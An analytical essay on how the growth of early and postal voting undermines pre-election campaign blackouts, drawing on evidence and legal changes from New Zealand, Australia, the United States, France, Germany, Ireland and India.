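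In New Zealand in 2026, early voters leaned further left than election-day voters. In Farrar's table, Labour and the Greens together won 44 per cent of advance votes and 39 per cent of election-day votes. The smaller parties ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity did better on election day, while National's share was almost the same in both groups. *2026 Final Results by type* (Farrar, 2026) shows the same pattern in the final count. The Greens' highest share, 19 per cent, came from special voters.

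These gaps may reflect the last days of the campaign, or they may reflect differences in who votes early. Farrar suggests that people who decided late may have turned to Opportunity, and that ACT and New Zealand First may have gained from last-minute tactical voting. He also thinks Labour and the Greens may just have been better at getting their supporters to vote early. One reader of the blog offered a simpler explanation, that some families like to vote together on election day.

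In Queensland's 2024 state election, Labor lost with 46.2 per cent of the vote after preferences but narrowly won among people who voted on election day, with 50.6 per cent. The Australia Institute attributes part of the difference to early voters being more conservative. It also points out that election-day voters saw more of the campaign, including a late argument over abortion rights. The results alone can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows how early voters would have voted had they waited.

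People's circumstances also affect whether they vote early. Until 2010 every Australian who voted at a pre-poll centre had to declare a reason. The law still lists grounds for voting early, but most pre-poll voters no longer have to make a declaration. In February 2025 Parliament extended eligibility to people with disability and their carers, who then made up 14.5 per cent of postal voters.

### Voters who have already decided

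A person who has supported the same party for thirty years loses very little by voting before the blackout. If most early voters are like this, the coverage figure overstates the loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of people who vote during a blackout are still open to persuasion in the last days, compared with 10 per cent of those who vote before it. If 56 per cent of voters vote during the blackout, the persuadable people among them make up 11.2 per cent of all voters, and persuadable earlier voters make up 4.4 per cent. The blackout then covers 72 per cent of persuadable voters. If both groups were equally persuadable, it would cover 56 per cent.

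There is good reason to expect early voters to be somewhat more decided than election-day voters, because where voting early is a choice, undecided people can wait and committed ones have no need to. But many people vote early because they will be travelling, working or in hospital on election day, which is unrelated to whether they have made up their minds. The difference probably also shrinks as early voting spreads. When one voter in ten votes early, the group may consist largely of firm partisans and people with no alternative, but when more than half do, it must include many ordinary voters who just prefer to vote on an earlier day.

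Vote counts cannot show how large the difference is. Measuring it requires a survey that asks the same people when they voted and when they decided. Even then, some will misremember, and others will report deciding on the day they voted because voting forced the decision. This last group matters for a blackout because they might have stayed undecided until Saturday if they had not been able to vote earlier.

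If late campaigning in a general election persuades as few people as Kalla and Broockman found, a blackout that covers only a small share of the vote does little harm to most voters, whichever day they vote. The same fall in coverage would matter more in a referendum or a party primary.

### Retimed announcements

Early voting also changes the best time to make an announcement. A party that releases a policy at time *t* can influence at most 1 − *F*(*t*) of the votes, the share not yet cast. That share is 100 per cent before voting opens. In Australia, it had fallen to a little over 60 per cent by the end of 30 April 2025, counting postal votes that had probably been completed as already cast. Each weekday of delay in the final week reduced it by about another five percentage points through in-person voting alone.

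This gives parties a reason to make their main announcements just before advance voting opens. Advertising usually surges before a silence period for a similar reason, but the deadline for these announcements is the first day of voting.

The strength of the incentive depends on how long a message's effect lasts. An advertisement whose effect halves every two days, run on the night before pre-poll voting opens, will have lost about 98 per cent of its effect by election day, which was still the busiest day of voting by far in 2025. A party would do better to save most of its advertising for the end. A promise to cut taxes, which voters may remember for weeks, gains more from an early release.

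Parties sometimes announce policies after many people have already voted. *Election update* (Oliver, 2026) reported on 3 November that 913,762 people in New Zealand had voted by Sunday 1 November. That was about 24 per cent of enrolled voters and 32 per cent of everyone who eventually voted. At the same stage in 2023, 712,192 people had voted, or 25 per cent of the eventual total, so the share of voters that a final-week policy would miss had risen by about seven points. Labour still announced a new policy on household bills in the final week of the 2026 campaign. It may have thought that a late promise would get more attention, or that its opponents would have less time to attack it.

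A single late release doesn't show whether parties brought other announcements forward. Australia is a better test because its pre-poll period shrank from three weeks to two between the 2019 and 2022 elections. If parties time major policy releases for just before early voting begins, those releases should have come about a week closer to election day in 2022 than in 2019.

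## What goes wrong for votes cast outside the protected period?

People who vote before a blackout miss its quiet day or two and the last news of the campaign. They usually can't change their vote if that news changes their minds. Early voting can also affect people who wait, because they may learn how others have voted before they vote themselves. Early voters' lack of information is a different problem from later voters having information they weren't meant to have, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

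### Votes for candidates who had left the race

A vote for a candidate who has withdrawn is the clearest sign that a voter lacked relevant information. California held its presidential primary on 5 February 2008, about four weeks after counties began mailing ballots. John Edwards, a Democrat, and Rudy Giuliani, a Republican, withdrew on 30 January, but their names stayed on the ballot.

People who choose to vote by mail may differ from those who vote at polling places, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Meredith and Malhotra (2008), in *Can October Surprise?*, avoided this problem by using a Californian law that let county officials make a precinct, the smallest voting district, vote entirely by mail if it had no more than 250 registered voters. Voters in larger precincts could choose how to vote. A precinct with 245 voters is probably similar to one with 255, so a sudden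 difference in results at the threshold is likely to come from the voting method. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

People who vote by mail can't take into account a candidate's withdrawal after they have voted. They can still look up every candidate while filling in the ballot at home, so it was reasonable for advocates of postal elections to hope for better-informed voters, a hope Kousser and Mullin (2013) note in *Will Vote-by-Mail Elections Increase Participation?*, their study of California's small precincts.

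Meredith and Malhotra found that all-mail voting made people more likely to choose candidates who had withdrawn after the ballots went out. Among the remaining candidates, Barack Obama, who had won the South Carolina primary ten days before election day, did worse in the all-mail precincts, according to a summary by Morton, Muller and colleagues in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015). They suggest later voters were joining a bandwagon, though some may simply have learned more about Obama in the meantime.

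Morton and colleagues describe the differences as significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the differences were large. The comparison also understates the disadvantage of voting early, because many people in the ordinary precincts voted by mail too. Suppose 80 per cent of voters in the all-mail precincts and 40 per cent of voters elsewhere had returned their ballots before a candidate withdrew. The precincts would differ by only 40 percentage points in the share of voters who missed the news, so the effect on each of those voters would be two and a half times the measured difference.

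Major candidates rarely leave the race in the last week of a general election, so the result applies mainly to primaries. Paul Gronke, co-editor of the journal that published the study's final version in 2011, called early voting in presidential primaries "a much different animal", according to Eurasia Review's *Is An Early Vote A Wasted Vote In Primary Elections?*. Meredith and Malhotra thought election officials might need to reconsider when early voting begins, according to The Journalist's Resource, a research digest for reporters.

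### A letter eleven days before the election

Late news can also change how voters see candidates who are still running. James Comey, the director of the FBI, had testified that the inquiry into Hillary Clinton's private email server was complete. On 28 October 2016 he told Congress that investigators had found more relevant emails. By then, early voting had begun in 35 states.

*Leveraging an October Surprise to Estimate Coattail Effects* (McCrary, 2025) compares counties where anyone could vote early before that date with counties where this wasn't possible, measuring how each group's results changed since 2012. It estimates that exposure to the letter raised Donald Trump's share of the vote by 3.2 percentage points and lowered Clinton's by 2 points. A second comparison uses six states that report early and election-day votes separately. For a county with about ten days of early voting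 before the letter, the estimated effect was a 2-point gain for Trump and a 3-point loss for Clinton.

Some of the effect seems to have come from people staying at home. North Carolina publishes daily counts of early voters by party registration, and McCrary estimates that the letter reduced registered Democrats' share of early turnout by 2.3 points.

The main estimate looks implausibly large. The letter could make the two groups of counties differ only because some people had voted before it came out. If those people made up a quarter of voters in the early-voting counties, a 3.2-point difference would mean that the letter raised Trump's share by nearly 13 points among people who voted after it. That would be an extraordinary effect for one piece of news about a very well-known candidate. Michigan and Pennsylvania, which had no early voting before the letter, may have been moving towards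 the Republicans for other reasons. McCrary found no significant earlier differences in campaign activity or voters' intentions between the two kinds of state, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Two other events came even closer to polling day. In Montana, a candidate for the House of Representatives assaulted a journalist the night before the election, and a 2020 study by Graham and Svolik found that this hurt him among moderate voters on election day. In Spain in 2004, terrorists bombed trains in Madrid three days before a general election, and Montalvo (2011) found that the attack cost the governing party votes. McCrary describes both studies as using a similar method, which relies on some people having voted before the event. Together with the California result, these studies make it fairly safe to conclude that late news changes some votes, though how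 many depends on the news.

Missing late news can sometimes protect a voter. Someone who voted in mid-October 2016 could not have been swayed by the suspicion that Comey's first letter about the new emails raised. Two days before the election, he told Congress that the emails had not changed the FBI's conclusion about Clinton. Early voters are fully protected from the last-minute charges that blackouts are meant to prevent, but they also miss true and useful news that comes out after they vote.

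### Which early voters lose something

McCrary (2025), in *Early Voting and Late-Election Information*, draws a precise line between committed and persuadable voters with a model of two candidates, one at −1 on a left–right scale and the other at +1. A voter's own position is θ. Late news gives the left-hand candidate an advantage Δ, which is negative when the news favours the right. Voting brings some satisfaction, *m*, and has a cost, *c*. On election day, a right-leaning voter supports the right-hand candidate if

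4θ + *m* − *c* > Δ

The term 4θ measures how much the voter prefers the right-hand candidate's policies. It is the difference between the squared distances to the two candidates, (θ + 1)² − (θ − 1)².

Let *D* be the largest advantage that late news could give the left-hand candidate. McCrary calls a voter a strong partisan if 4θ + *m* − *c* is greater than *D*, because that person will vote for the right-hand candidate whatever happens. If 4θ is greater than *D* but the full sum is not, the voter is a weak partisan, who might stay at home after bad news but would never switch sides. If 4θ is less than *D*, the voter is a swing voter, who might come to prefer the other candidate. For example, if *D* is 2 and the cost of voting (*c*) exceeds the satisfaction (*m*) by 0.4, a voter with θ = 0.7 is a strong partisan, one with θ = 0.55 is a weak partisan and one with θ = 0.3 is a swing voter.

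Strong partisans gain by voting early because they avoid the risk that a long queue or a broken machine will stop them from voting on election day. Weak partisans and swing voters who vote early give up the chance to respond to late news. They consider their own loss but ignore how an election decided by less informed votes affects everyone else, so too many of them may vote early.

Early voting can still improve the result. If voting on election day is harder for one side's supporters, for instance because queues are longer in poorer neighbourhoods, an easier alternative brings in people who would otherwise not vote. In McCrary's model, early voting helps when this gain is large enough and does harm when the late news is important enough. The best arrangement may be early voting that is easy enough to attract strong partisans but no one else. That would be hard to achieve, since many people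 vote early for reasons unrelated to how decided they are.

The model covers only news whose timing nobody chooses, such as an accident or a journalist's discovery, and not announcements that candidates can bring forward.

### The effect of a lost pause

Campaign silences were usually justified as giving voters time to reflect, but a voter can miss late news and still have had that time. People in California's all-mail precincts who returned their ballots early missed news, advertising, conversations and thinking time all at once. The votes for withdrawn candidates were clearly a result of the missing news. McCrary's study of 2016 also measures a response to an event. Neither is evidence about whether people would choose differently after a day without campaigning, and no study seems to have tested this directly.

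To test it, researchers would need groups of voters who received the same news and campaign messages but had different amounts of quiet before they voted. They could, for example, randomly encourage some Australians to vote on the last Wednesday before an election, just before the blackout, and others to vote on the Friday. Some weeks later, they could ask both groups whether they would vote the same way again. If the blackout helps people reflect, fewer of the Friday voters should want to change their votes. A single election wouldn't be enough, because something important might happen on the Thursday.

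### When late voters already know the result

Until 2005, French citizens in Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana, Saint Pierre and Miquelon, and French Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as mainland France, but several hours later. At 8 p.m. in Paris, when the last mainland polls closed, television channels announced estimates based on exit polls and early counts. These estimates were very accurate. In the 1981 presidential run-off, the winner's estimated share was 51.7 per cent, and his final share was 51.76 per cent.

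Voters in French Polynesia could know the result by about 9 a.m. local time, and those in the territories near the American continent by about 2 p.m. Their votes could hardly ever change the result, because the mainland had about 96 per cent of the French population and these western territories had only about 1.5 per cent of the electorate.

In 2002 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws and oversees presidential elections, suggested that these territories should vote first. A 2003 constitutional amendment removed the word "Sunday" from the article on presidential elections, and since 2005 the western territories have voted on Saturday. The overseas ministry said access to mainland results was likely to increase abstention and might influence people's choices.

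Morton and colleagues used the reform to test the first of those claims. France also has territories east of the mainland, where people had always voted before the results came out. If the western territories had followed the same trend, turnout would have risen by about the same amount in both.

| Average turnout | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories (moved to Saturday) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
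| Eastern territories (no change) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

These rounded averages imply that the reform raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. Morton and colleagues estimate 11, which means that knowing the result had kept roughly one registered voter in nine at home. When they added the mainland and every presidential election from 1981 to 2012, their estimates ranged from 6 points in the simplest model to 18 in one that allowed each area its own trend.

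The reform also moved voting to Saturday, which some people may find easier. If Saturday voting raised turnout, it should also have done so in parliamentary elections, where a local seat stays undecided whatever happens on the mainland. Morton and colleagues found no significant effect there. But their simplest estimate was a rise of 4 points with a margin of error of about 10, so Saturday voting could still account for part of the increase in presidential elections. The study also has only five territories that changed their voting day. It is good evidence that knowing the result reduces turnout, but the size of the effect is less certain.

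The evidence on support for the expected winner is weaker. Before the reform, candidates with a bigger lead on the mainland tended to do better against their rivals in the western territories. Afterwards, the relationship reversed. Morton and colleagues interpret this as a bandwagon effect that disappeared once voters no longer knew who had won. With ordinary standard errors, the change is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser threshold than researchers usually apply. Morton and colleagues also can't tell whether people had switched to the winner or the loser's supporters had stayed at home.

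A more serious problem is that the period after the reform contains only two elections, with two rounds each. Nicolas Sarkozy led by five to just over six points in 2007, and François Hollande led by one to just over three points in 2012. If the western territories liked Hollande better than Sarkozy, the relationship would have turned negative without any bandwagon effect.

The turnout result doesn't apply directly to early voting. French overseas voters knew the outcome almost for certain, whereas a survey of early voters leaves considerable doubt. Such a survey may even show a close race, which Morton and colleagues note could in theory raise turnout among those yet to vote. An 11-point fall is therefore probably much larger than a typical leak would cause.

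### Polls that include people who have already voted

Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries in which 59 allowed exit polls, and 41 of those banned publication until all voting had ended. Such a ban is easy to apply when everyone votes on one day, because pollsters working the week before can only ask people how they intend to vote. When people vote by post, the same poll also includes some who have already voted, and their answers are much like those in an exit poll.

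Section 32(2) of Germany's Federal Elections Act forbids publishing, before voting ends, the results of surveys that ask people how they voted. Shortly before the federal election of 26 September 2021, German courts had to consider whether this ban applied to postal votes. A legal analysis from the Bundestag, the German parliament, says that courts and scholars had rarely considered the question.

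The polling company forsa wanted to publish surveys that combined the answers of postal voters with those of people who had not yet voted. The Federal Returning Officer, who oversees federal elections, argued in the press release *2021 Bundestag Election* (2021) that publishing such surveys broke the law if the pollster asked postal voters whether they had already voted and for whom. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Dürfen Briefwähler von Umfrageinstituten berücksichtigt werden?* (2021) also argued against the practice, saying that it conflicted with the purpose of the ban and with the principle of free elections.

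On 16 September the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled for forsa. The next day the higher court for the state of Hesse suspended that decision while it considered the case, because publication could not be undone, according to a second press release from the Federal Returning Officer. On 22 September, four days before the election, the higher court upheld the Wiesbaden ruling. The ban did not apply to surveys that included postal voters' answers in a combined figure.

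The wording of section 32(2) had not changed, but more of the information it was meant to hold back could now reach people before they voted. *Wahlrechtliche Anpassungsbedarfe aus Erfahrungen der Bundestagswahl 2021* (2022), an article in the journal of Germany's Federal Statistical Office, called for an amendment, arguing that surveys with a high share of postal voters could in effect match the real result and influence other people's votes.

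That probably overstates the danger of a combined poll. If 800 of its respondents have already voted, a separate figure for them would still have a margin of error of about three points for a party on 25 per cent, far wider than the error in a typical French election-night estimate. Readers can't separate those votes from other people's intentions in the combined figure. They also learn little more than they would from an ordinary poll, since most people who say they will vote for a party a few days before an election presumably do so.

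A ban on combined polls would also have a drawback. Postal voters often differ politically from other voters, so a poll that left them out would misrepresent the electorate in the last weeks of the campaign. The case for a ban is stronger when a pollster publishes postal voters' answers separately, which the ruling on combined figures did not permit.

Britain's law is worded more broadly. Section 66A of the Representation of the People Act 1983 covers parliamentary elections and local elections in England and Wales. Parliament added the ban through a law passed in 2000, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. The text, reproduced in Pack's *Section 66a, 1983 Representation of the People Act*, forbids publishing, before the poll closes, any statement about how people have voted or any forecast of the result that is based on information voters gave "after they have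 voted". The ban also applies if a reader might reasonably take the statement or forecast to be based on such information.

Those words don't limit the ban to election day or to people leaving a polling station. Read literally, the ban covers what a postal voter tells a pollster ten days before the election. It also explicitly mentions forecasts, unlike section 32(2). A British newspaper that published a poll like forsa's would have to argue that its figures were neither a statement about votes already cast nor a forecast based on them.

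The British ban on exit polls applies to ordinary people too. Pack warns in *Publishing exit polls in advance is banned* that it can cover someone who reposts another person's account of how they voted. He also warns people who attend the opening of returned postal votes not to publish claims about who is ahead. The ban has no fixed starting date because it depends on somebody having voted, so it begins with the first postal vote, however early that is.

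## What did lawmakers do when the blackout no longer fitted the vote?

The British ban on exit polls starts with the first vote, however early, but most blackouts start on a fixed date. Where many people vote before that date, lawmakers can keep the blackout as it is, replace it, apply it at polling places, move it with the voting, lengthen it, or shorten the voting period instead. Australia, Ireland, New Zealand and India have each tried or considered at least one of these responses. Early voting was rarely the main reason, because politicians and regulators usually worried more about the internet.

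### Australia's unfinished repeal

The Australian Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, which reviews every federal election, has raised doubts about the broadcast blackout after four elections in a row.

| Election | Report | The committee's position on the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2015 | The government should examine whether it has a future |
| 2016 | 2018 | The rules lack consistency, and the committee should return to them |
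| 2019 | 2020 | The government should review it with a view to lifting the restrictions on commercial radio and television |
| 2022 | 2023 | Parliament should remove it, provided that it also passes a law on truth in political advertising |

Broadcasters mostly complained to the committee that the ban applied to them and not to their online competitors. George Williams, a law professor, told the inquiry into the 2019 election that it made little sense to start a blackout after millions of people had voted. He also suggested a longer campaign, so that parties could explain their policies before early voting opened.

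While Bill Shorten led the Labor Party (2013 to 2019), a committee chaired by the Liberal senator Ian Macdonald had already cited the growth of pre-poll voting as a reason to review the blackout, SBS reported. Shorten wanted to keep the ban and thought a short break from television advertisements did no harm in a long campaign.

The committee explained its reasons most fully in its report on the next election, *Conduct of the 2022 federal election* (2023). The report mentions that more than 7.9 million of the 15.5 million votes in 2022 were cast before election day, but the committee's final reasoning leaves out early voting. The committee concluded that the blackout was no longer relevant because it missed many channels of communication and other bodies were acting against misinformation. Early voting strengthened the case against the blackout, but the committee would probably have made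 that case anyway.

If the main problem was that the ban didn't cover every channel, Parliament could have extended it, an idea that had considerable support. Labor's national secretary and the state director of the New South Wales Nationals told the committee they favoured a blackout on all paid advertising. Facebook had told the previous inquiry that if lawmakers kept the ban, it would support extending it to online advertising. Researchers at the University of Canberra called it "crazy" to restrict only broadcasters, but they also warned against simply repealing the ban and suggested limiting the amount of advertising in the last days.

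The gap in the rules also confused viewers. The media regulator received 34 complaints about election advertisements during the 2022 blackout, mostly from people who had seen one while streaming. It found that none of the broadcasters involved had aired the advertisements. Extending the ban to streaming would have prevented this confusion.

The committee chose conditional repeal of the blackout. It said a blackout was meant to protect voters from undue influence by the biggest or most persuasive advertising spend, and it had already recommended spending caps and a law against misleading political advertising. Both can apply throughout a campaign, so they can help people who vote two weeks early as well as those who vote on the last day. Neither gives anyone a quiet period before voting, so the committee was in effect giving that up and relying on other rules to limit the influence of money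 and false claims.

After Labor won in 2022, the committee made repeal of the blackout depend on a truth-in-advertising law. That condition was politically difficult. In 2020, when the Coalition was in government, the same committee had opposed such laws, arguing that voters were the best judges of what was true. Free TV Australia wants repeal considered separately from truth-in-advertising laws. It argues that broadcasters can't assess whether political claims are true, and that the person who authorises an advertisement should be liable.

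The government nevertheless put both into one bill, which the House of Representatives received on 18 November 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's official record, *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024). The bill would have removed the blackout from the broadcasting laws and prohibited certain inaccurate and misleading electoral material, including deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). It would also have required labels on electoral material made or altered with digital technology, and set up an Electoral Communications Panel, which Free TV says would have investigated breaches. The bill lapsed on 28 March 2025, when Parliament was dissolved for the election.

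Repealing the blackout in a separate bill might have had a better chance, because opponents of truth laws would have had nothing in it to object to. This is hard to prove, because the government introduced the combined bill only four months before the dissolution, and a shorter one could also have run out of time. The repeal did not pass, so the blackout still applied in 2025. When SBS asked the regulator about the rule during that campaign, the regulator said any change was a matter for Parliament.

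The Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters adopted its next inquiry, the *Inquiry into the 2025 federal election*, on 3 September 2025. Its interim report, in June 2026, made 13 recommendations. Much of the attention went to behaviour at polling places. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, reported that the Australian Electoral Commission had recorded more than 2,200 complaints about campaigners' behaviour, advertising and the handling of postal votes. The committee also recommended reviewing pre-poll arrangements as more people vote early, according to The Southern Wire's *An assault on democracy according to inquiry* (2026).

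The final report was due in November 2026, and the committee does not seem to have tabled it by early December. According to The Daily Aus' *Federal Election inquiry finds some voters felt 'harassed'*, the committee still had to examine electoral reforms, the use of AI in campaigns, and foreign and domestic interference. Australian broadcasters still have to observe the blackout, eleven years after the committee first asked whether it should continue.

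### Ireland's duty of care

Ireland moved much faster, partly because its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could withdraw the broadcast moratorium without an Act of parliament. It had issued the moratorium as guidance under its own code for news and current affairs. The regulator opened a public consultation on 7 August 2024, closed it four weeks later and published its decision on 1 November.

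The consultation offered five options:

1. keep the moratorium as it was;
2. make it longer or shorter;
3. limit it to certain kinds of coverage;
4. abolish it and give broadcasters a positive obligation instead, such as a duty to take particular care with election material;
5. abolish it and rely on the rest of the code.

All seven broadcasters that responded wanted to abolish the moratorium. Five organisations with a regulatory, political or advocacy role split among the last four options, and six individuals split between keeping the moratorium and abolishing it. The responses are a poor guide to public opinion because more than a third came from the companies the moratorium restricts.

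The regulator had also commissioned a survey from the polling company Ipsos B&A in June 2024. It found that 52 per cent of respondents thought the moratorium was ineffective, but only 32 per cent wanted to remove all restrictions. 41 per cent wanted to keep the moratorium unchanged, and 23 per cent wanted restrictions only during polling hours.

So 64 per cent wanted some restriction, while 52 per cent thought the moratorium ineffective. These figures add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of respondents held both views. Some of them may have thought a better rule could work. Others may have liked a quiet day before the vote, whether or not it improved anyone's judgement. Either way, the survey offers only weak support for abolishing the rule without replacing it.

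The regulator chose the fourth option. Broadcasters may now discuss the election up to and during the vote, but in what the regulator calls the "critical election period" they should take special care with information that they believe, or ought reasonably to believe, someone has circulated to mislead people or cause harm. This can include true information if the person releasing it timed its release to exaggerate its importance. Broadcasters should also avoid speculating about the result during polling hours, and wait until the polls close before reporting exit polls or opinion polls.

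Suppose someone leaks a party leader's private emails at 6 p.m. on the day before an Irish election. Under the moratorium, radio and television stations could not have discussed them. Under the new guidance, a station can report the leak, question who released the emails and why, and broadcast the leader's answer. This addresses the problem Emmanuel Macron's campaign faced in 2017. The regulator pointed out that broadcasters' reports also circulate online, so a correction can reach people outside their own audience.

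Broadcasters have less certainty under the new rules. A station manager could comply with the moratorium by looking at a clock, but an editor now has to judge a stranger's motives within an hour or two, perhaps while rival stations are already running the story. The regulator can criticise a bad decision only after the votes are in. A cautious editor might ignore a true and important story to avoid the risk, which would partly restore the blackout without any rule requiring it.

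Ireland held a general election on 29 November 2024, four weeks after the change. One election isn't enough to judge how well the duty works, because nobody knows what editors would have done under the ordinary code, which already required them to be fair and impartial.

The duty also keeps a time window. The regulator considered the risks especially acute on polling day and the day before, the same two days the moratorium had covered. If most Irish people started voting a week early, special care in the last two days would come too late for them, as the moratorium would have.

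### Two causes that are easy to confuse

The Irish regulator based its decision on the growth of online media and gave no weight to early voting. It had little reason to consider early voting, because most Irish voters have to vote in person on polling day and nearly everyone who voted did so during the moratorium.

Ireland is therefore good evidence that a shift to online media can end a blackout even when the blackout still covers the whole voting period. It provides no evidence about the effect of early voting. The regulator cited the Australian reviews in support of its decision, but it used only their point about online media and did not mention that Australian witnesses had also complained about the blackout's timing.

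No country discussed here has repealed a blackout because of early voting alone. New Zealand comes closest to testing whether early voting would be enough, because its election-day ban covers individual social media posts and so has a smaller gap in the channels it covers. Its problem is mainly timing. Two-thirds of the votes counted on election night in 2026 were cast in advance, yet New Zealand still has the ban. One country can't settle the question, but this suggests that lawmakers tolerate a rule that misses voters more readily than one that burdens some media companies and spares their competitors. Those companies have lobbyists and know exactly how much money they lose, while a person who votes ten days early probably never notices losing a day of quiet.

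When a blackout is both too short and too narrow, lengthening or widening it alone is not enough, which makes each change less attractive. Repairing the Australian blackout would require both changes, which would restrict free speech much more. That makes repeal look reasonable even to people who would have accepted either change alone.

### New Zealand's ten metres

*2026 General Election*, the New Zealand Electoral Commission's guide for campaigners and voters, describes two sets of rules, one for the advance voting period and one for election day. In 2026, advance voting ran from 26 October to 6 November. During those 12 days parties could campaign and advertise almost anywhere. But inside an advance voting place, and within ten metres of its entrance, nobody could try to influence voters, display campaign material or use a megaphone in a political demonstration while voting was open.

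On Saturday 7 November, similar restrictions applied throughout the country until the polls closed at 7 p.m. Parties had to take down roadside signs beforehand and keep vehicles with campaign slogans out of public view. A private person's social media post could also break the law, because the exemption for personal political views online does not apply on election day. A party could leave its website up if it didn't update or advertise it that day and only people who chose to visit could see it.

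On Friday, a voter could walk past party signs and a campaigner handing out leaflets, as long as they were at least 11 metres from the door. On Saturday, a voter at the same building should have seen no campaign material beyond a few lapel badges and party colours. It is hard to see why only the Saturday voter needed that much protection.

The ten-metre zone has one advantage over a dated blackout. It applies at every advance voting place whenever people are voting there, so it would still cover every vote cast in person if advance voting doubled. But it offers much less protection. It can keep campaigners from pressing leaflets on people in a queue, but it can't give anyone time to think or stop a false claim from spreading the night before.

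New Zealand added a second zone for 2026. Nobody may provide free food, entertainment or drinks other than water within 100 metres of a voting place's entrance while voting is open. The rule exempts things that would happen anyway, such as coffee in a school staffroom, a food bank or refreshments at a *tangi* (a Māori funeral). These exemptions mean that even a rule based on distance requires some judgement.

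The New Zealand Electoral Commission doesn't monitor the buffer zones or people's conduct on election day, but it responds to complaints and can remove material that breaks the rules. It also warns campaigners that if they deliver leaflets on the Friday before election day, people may think the leaflets arrived on the day itself and complain. So the sharp boundary between Friday and Saturday confuses even people who obey the law.

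New Zealand's ban on polling voters about how they voted follows a different timetable, applying nationwide throughout the advance voting period. On election day, the ban extends to polling them about anything related to the election. This avoids the dispute that arose in Germany in 2021 over surveys that included postal voters, because pollsters in New Zealand may not ask early voters how they voted.

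Lawmakers could remove the contrast between Friday and Saturday by applying the full election-day ban to all 13 days of voting, but that would silence every party for the last two weeks of the campaign, when many people start paying attention. They could instead relax the election-day rules to match those for advance voting. Voters would lose little from this if the ban does as little for their judgement as the evidence on late persuasion suggests, but it would end a national day of quiet that some people may value for its own sake.

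Australia may move further towards rules based on place. The Southern Wire reports that the committee's interim report proposed regulated campaign zones beyond the existing six-metre exclusion area, in response to aggressive behaviour by campaigners at polling places.

### India's moving silence

India is too large to hold a general election on a single day. In 2024 it voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June, as officials and security forces moved from region to region. A single national blackout before the last phase would have come after most of the country had voted.

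Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act 1951 sets a separate silence for each polling area, covering the 48 hours before the poll there closes. During those hours nobody may hold a public election meeting or procession in the area, or show election material to the public there on television, in cinemas or by similar means. An area that votes on 26 April has its silence from the evening of 24 April, while parties can still hold rallies in places that vote in May.

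India's silence period covers almost everyone who votes in person, whichever phase they vote in. It may miss people who vote by post, which India allows for some groups, including members of the armed forces and some older voters. But India has avoided most of the loss of coverage seen in Australia and New Zealand, because everyone at a given polling station votes on the same day.

An area-by-area blackout is weak because television and the internet can carry a speech from a constituency that votes next week to viewers in one that votes tomorrow. In 2014 the Bharatiya Janata Party released its national manifesto on 7 April, the day the first voters went to the polls, in the north-eastern states of Assam and Tripura. Campaigning was supposed to have stopped there, but those voters could see the party's promises on the news.

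The Election Commission of India has since tried to limit this leakage. In 2019 it prohibited parties from releasing manifestos during the silence before any phase. It has also told party leaders speaking elsewhere not to ask for support, directly or indirectly, in constituencies where the silence has begun. That instruction is much harder to apply than a ban on local rallies, because a prime minister who praises the government's record in one state is also speaking to voters in another, even without mentioning them.

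A stricter rule could have barred national television from carrying campaign material whenever any area was silent. In 2024 that would have meant 14 days in total, because the seven periods of silence did not overlap. Someone voting in the last phase would have lost two weeks of coverage, mostly to protect voters hundreds of miles away.

India uses a short local blackout for campaigning, but it bans the publication of exit polls nationwide from the time voting opens in the first phase until half an hour after it closes in the last. The longer ban makes sense for exit polls because early voters' choices could influence people who vote up to six weeks later.

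Countries with ordinary early voting can't easily copy a blackout that moves from area to area. It works because officials know in advance when each area will vote, and because neighbours vote on the same day. On an Australian street, one household may vote by post, another early at a pre-poll centre, and a third on election day. Broadcasters couldn't apply a separate blackout to each household, and nobody knows when a postal voter will fill in the ballot.

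### A longer rule or a shorter vote

Lawmakers can also make the protected period as long as the voting period. A complete campaign silence of that length is impractical, but a narrower rule can last much longer without too great a burden. New Zealand's Independent Electoral Review, a panel the government set up in 2022, proposed such an extension for an offence concerning false information.

The offence consists of knowingly publishing a false statement in order to influence voters. At the time of the review, it covered only election day and the two days before. The panel recommended extending it to the whole advance voting period. If the two-day limit had applied to the 2026 election, the offence would have taken effect on Thursday 5 November. About 32 per cent of the people who eventually voted had done so by the previous Sunday.

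The extension would restrict far less speech than a longer blackout. A party could still advertise, criticise its opponents and make mistakes in good faith, since the offence covers only statements the publisher knows to be false. A newspaper could still print a reply. The extension would also give people who vote on the first day some protection against a lie published that morning.

The offence was originally justified because a false claim on election morning leaves no time for an answer. That reason is weaker in the early days of voting. A false claim on the first day of advance voting leaves nearly two weeks for an answer, and most people who hear it will vote after the reply has come out. The case for using criminal law that early depends on the few who vote before the reply reaches them. Their number grows each day, so a legislature could reasonably set the start a few days later than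 the panel proposed, but it would then have to explain why the first voters deserved less protection.

An offence that covers a longer period also has the usual limits of a criminal penalty. Police and prosecutors need evidence of what someone knew, and a court is unlikely to reach a verdict before the polls close. The offence may deter a party with a reputation to protect, but it will do less to stop someone posting anonymously.

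Australia instead tried leaving the blackout alone and shortening the voting period. The Australian Government's *Response to the report on the conduct of the 2019 federal election* (2024) quotes the electoral committee's recommendation that the law should limit pre-poll voting to the last two weeks. The committee had made the same recommendation after the 2016 election. By the 2022 election, the pre-poll period had fallen from three weeks to two.

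The shorter period did not stop the growth of early voting, but the blackout's coverage was only one possible reason for the change. The Poll Bludger's *JSCEM post election inquiry* (2020), a post on an Australian election blog, doubted that voters learn much from a typical campaign. It found cost a more persuasive argument, because so few people voted in the first week that the expense of opening polling places and supplying party volunteers to stand outside them was hard to justify.

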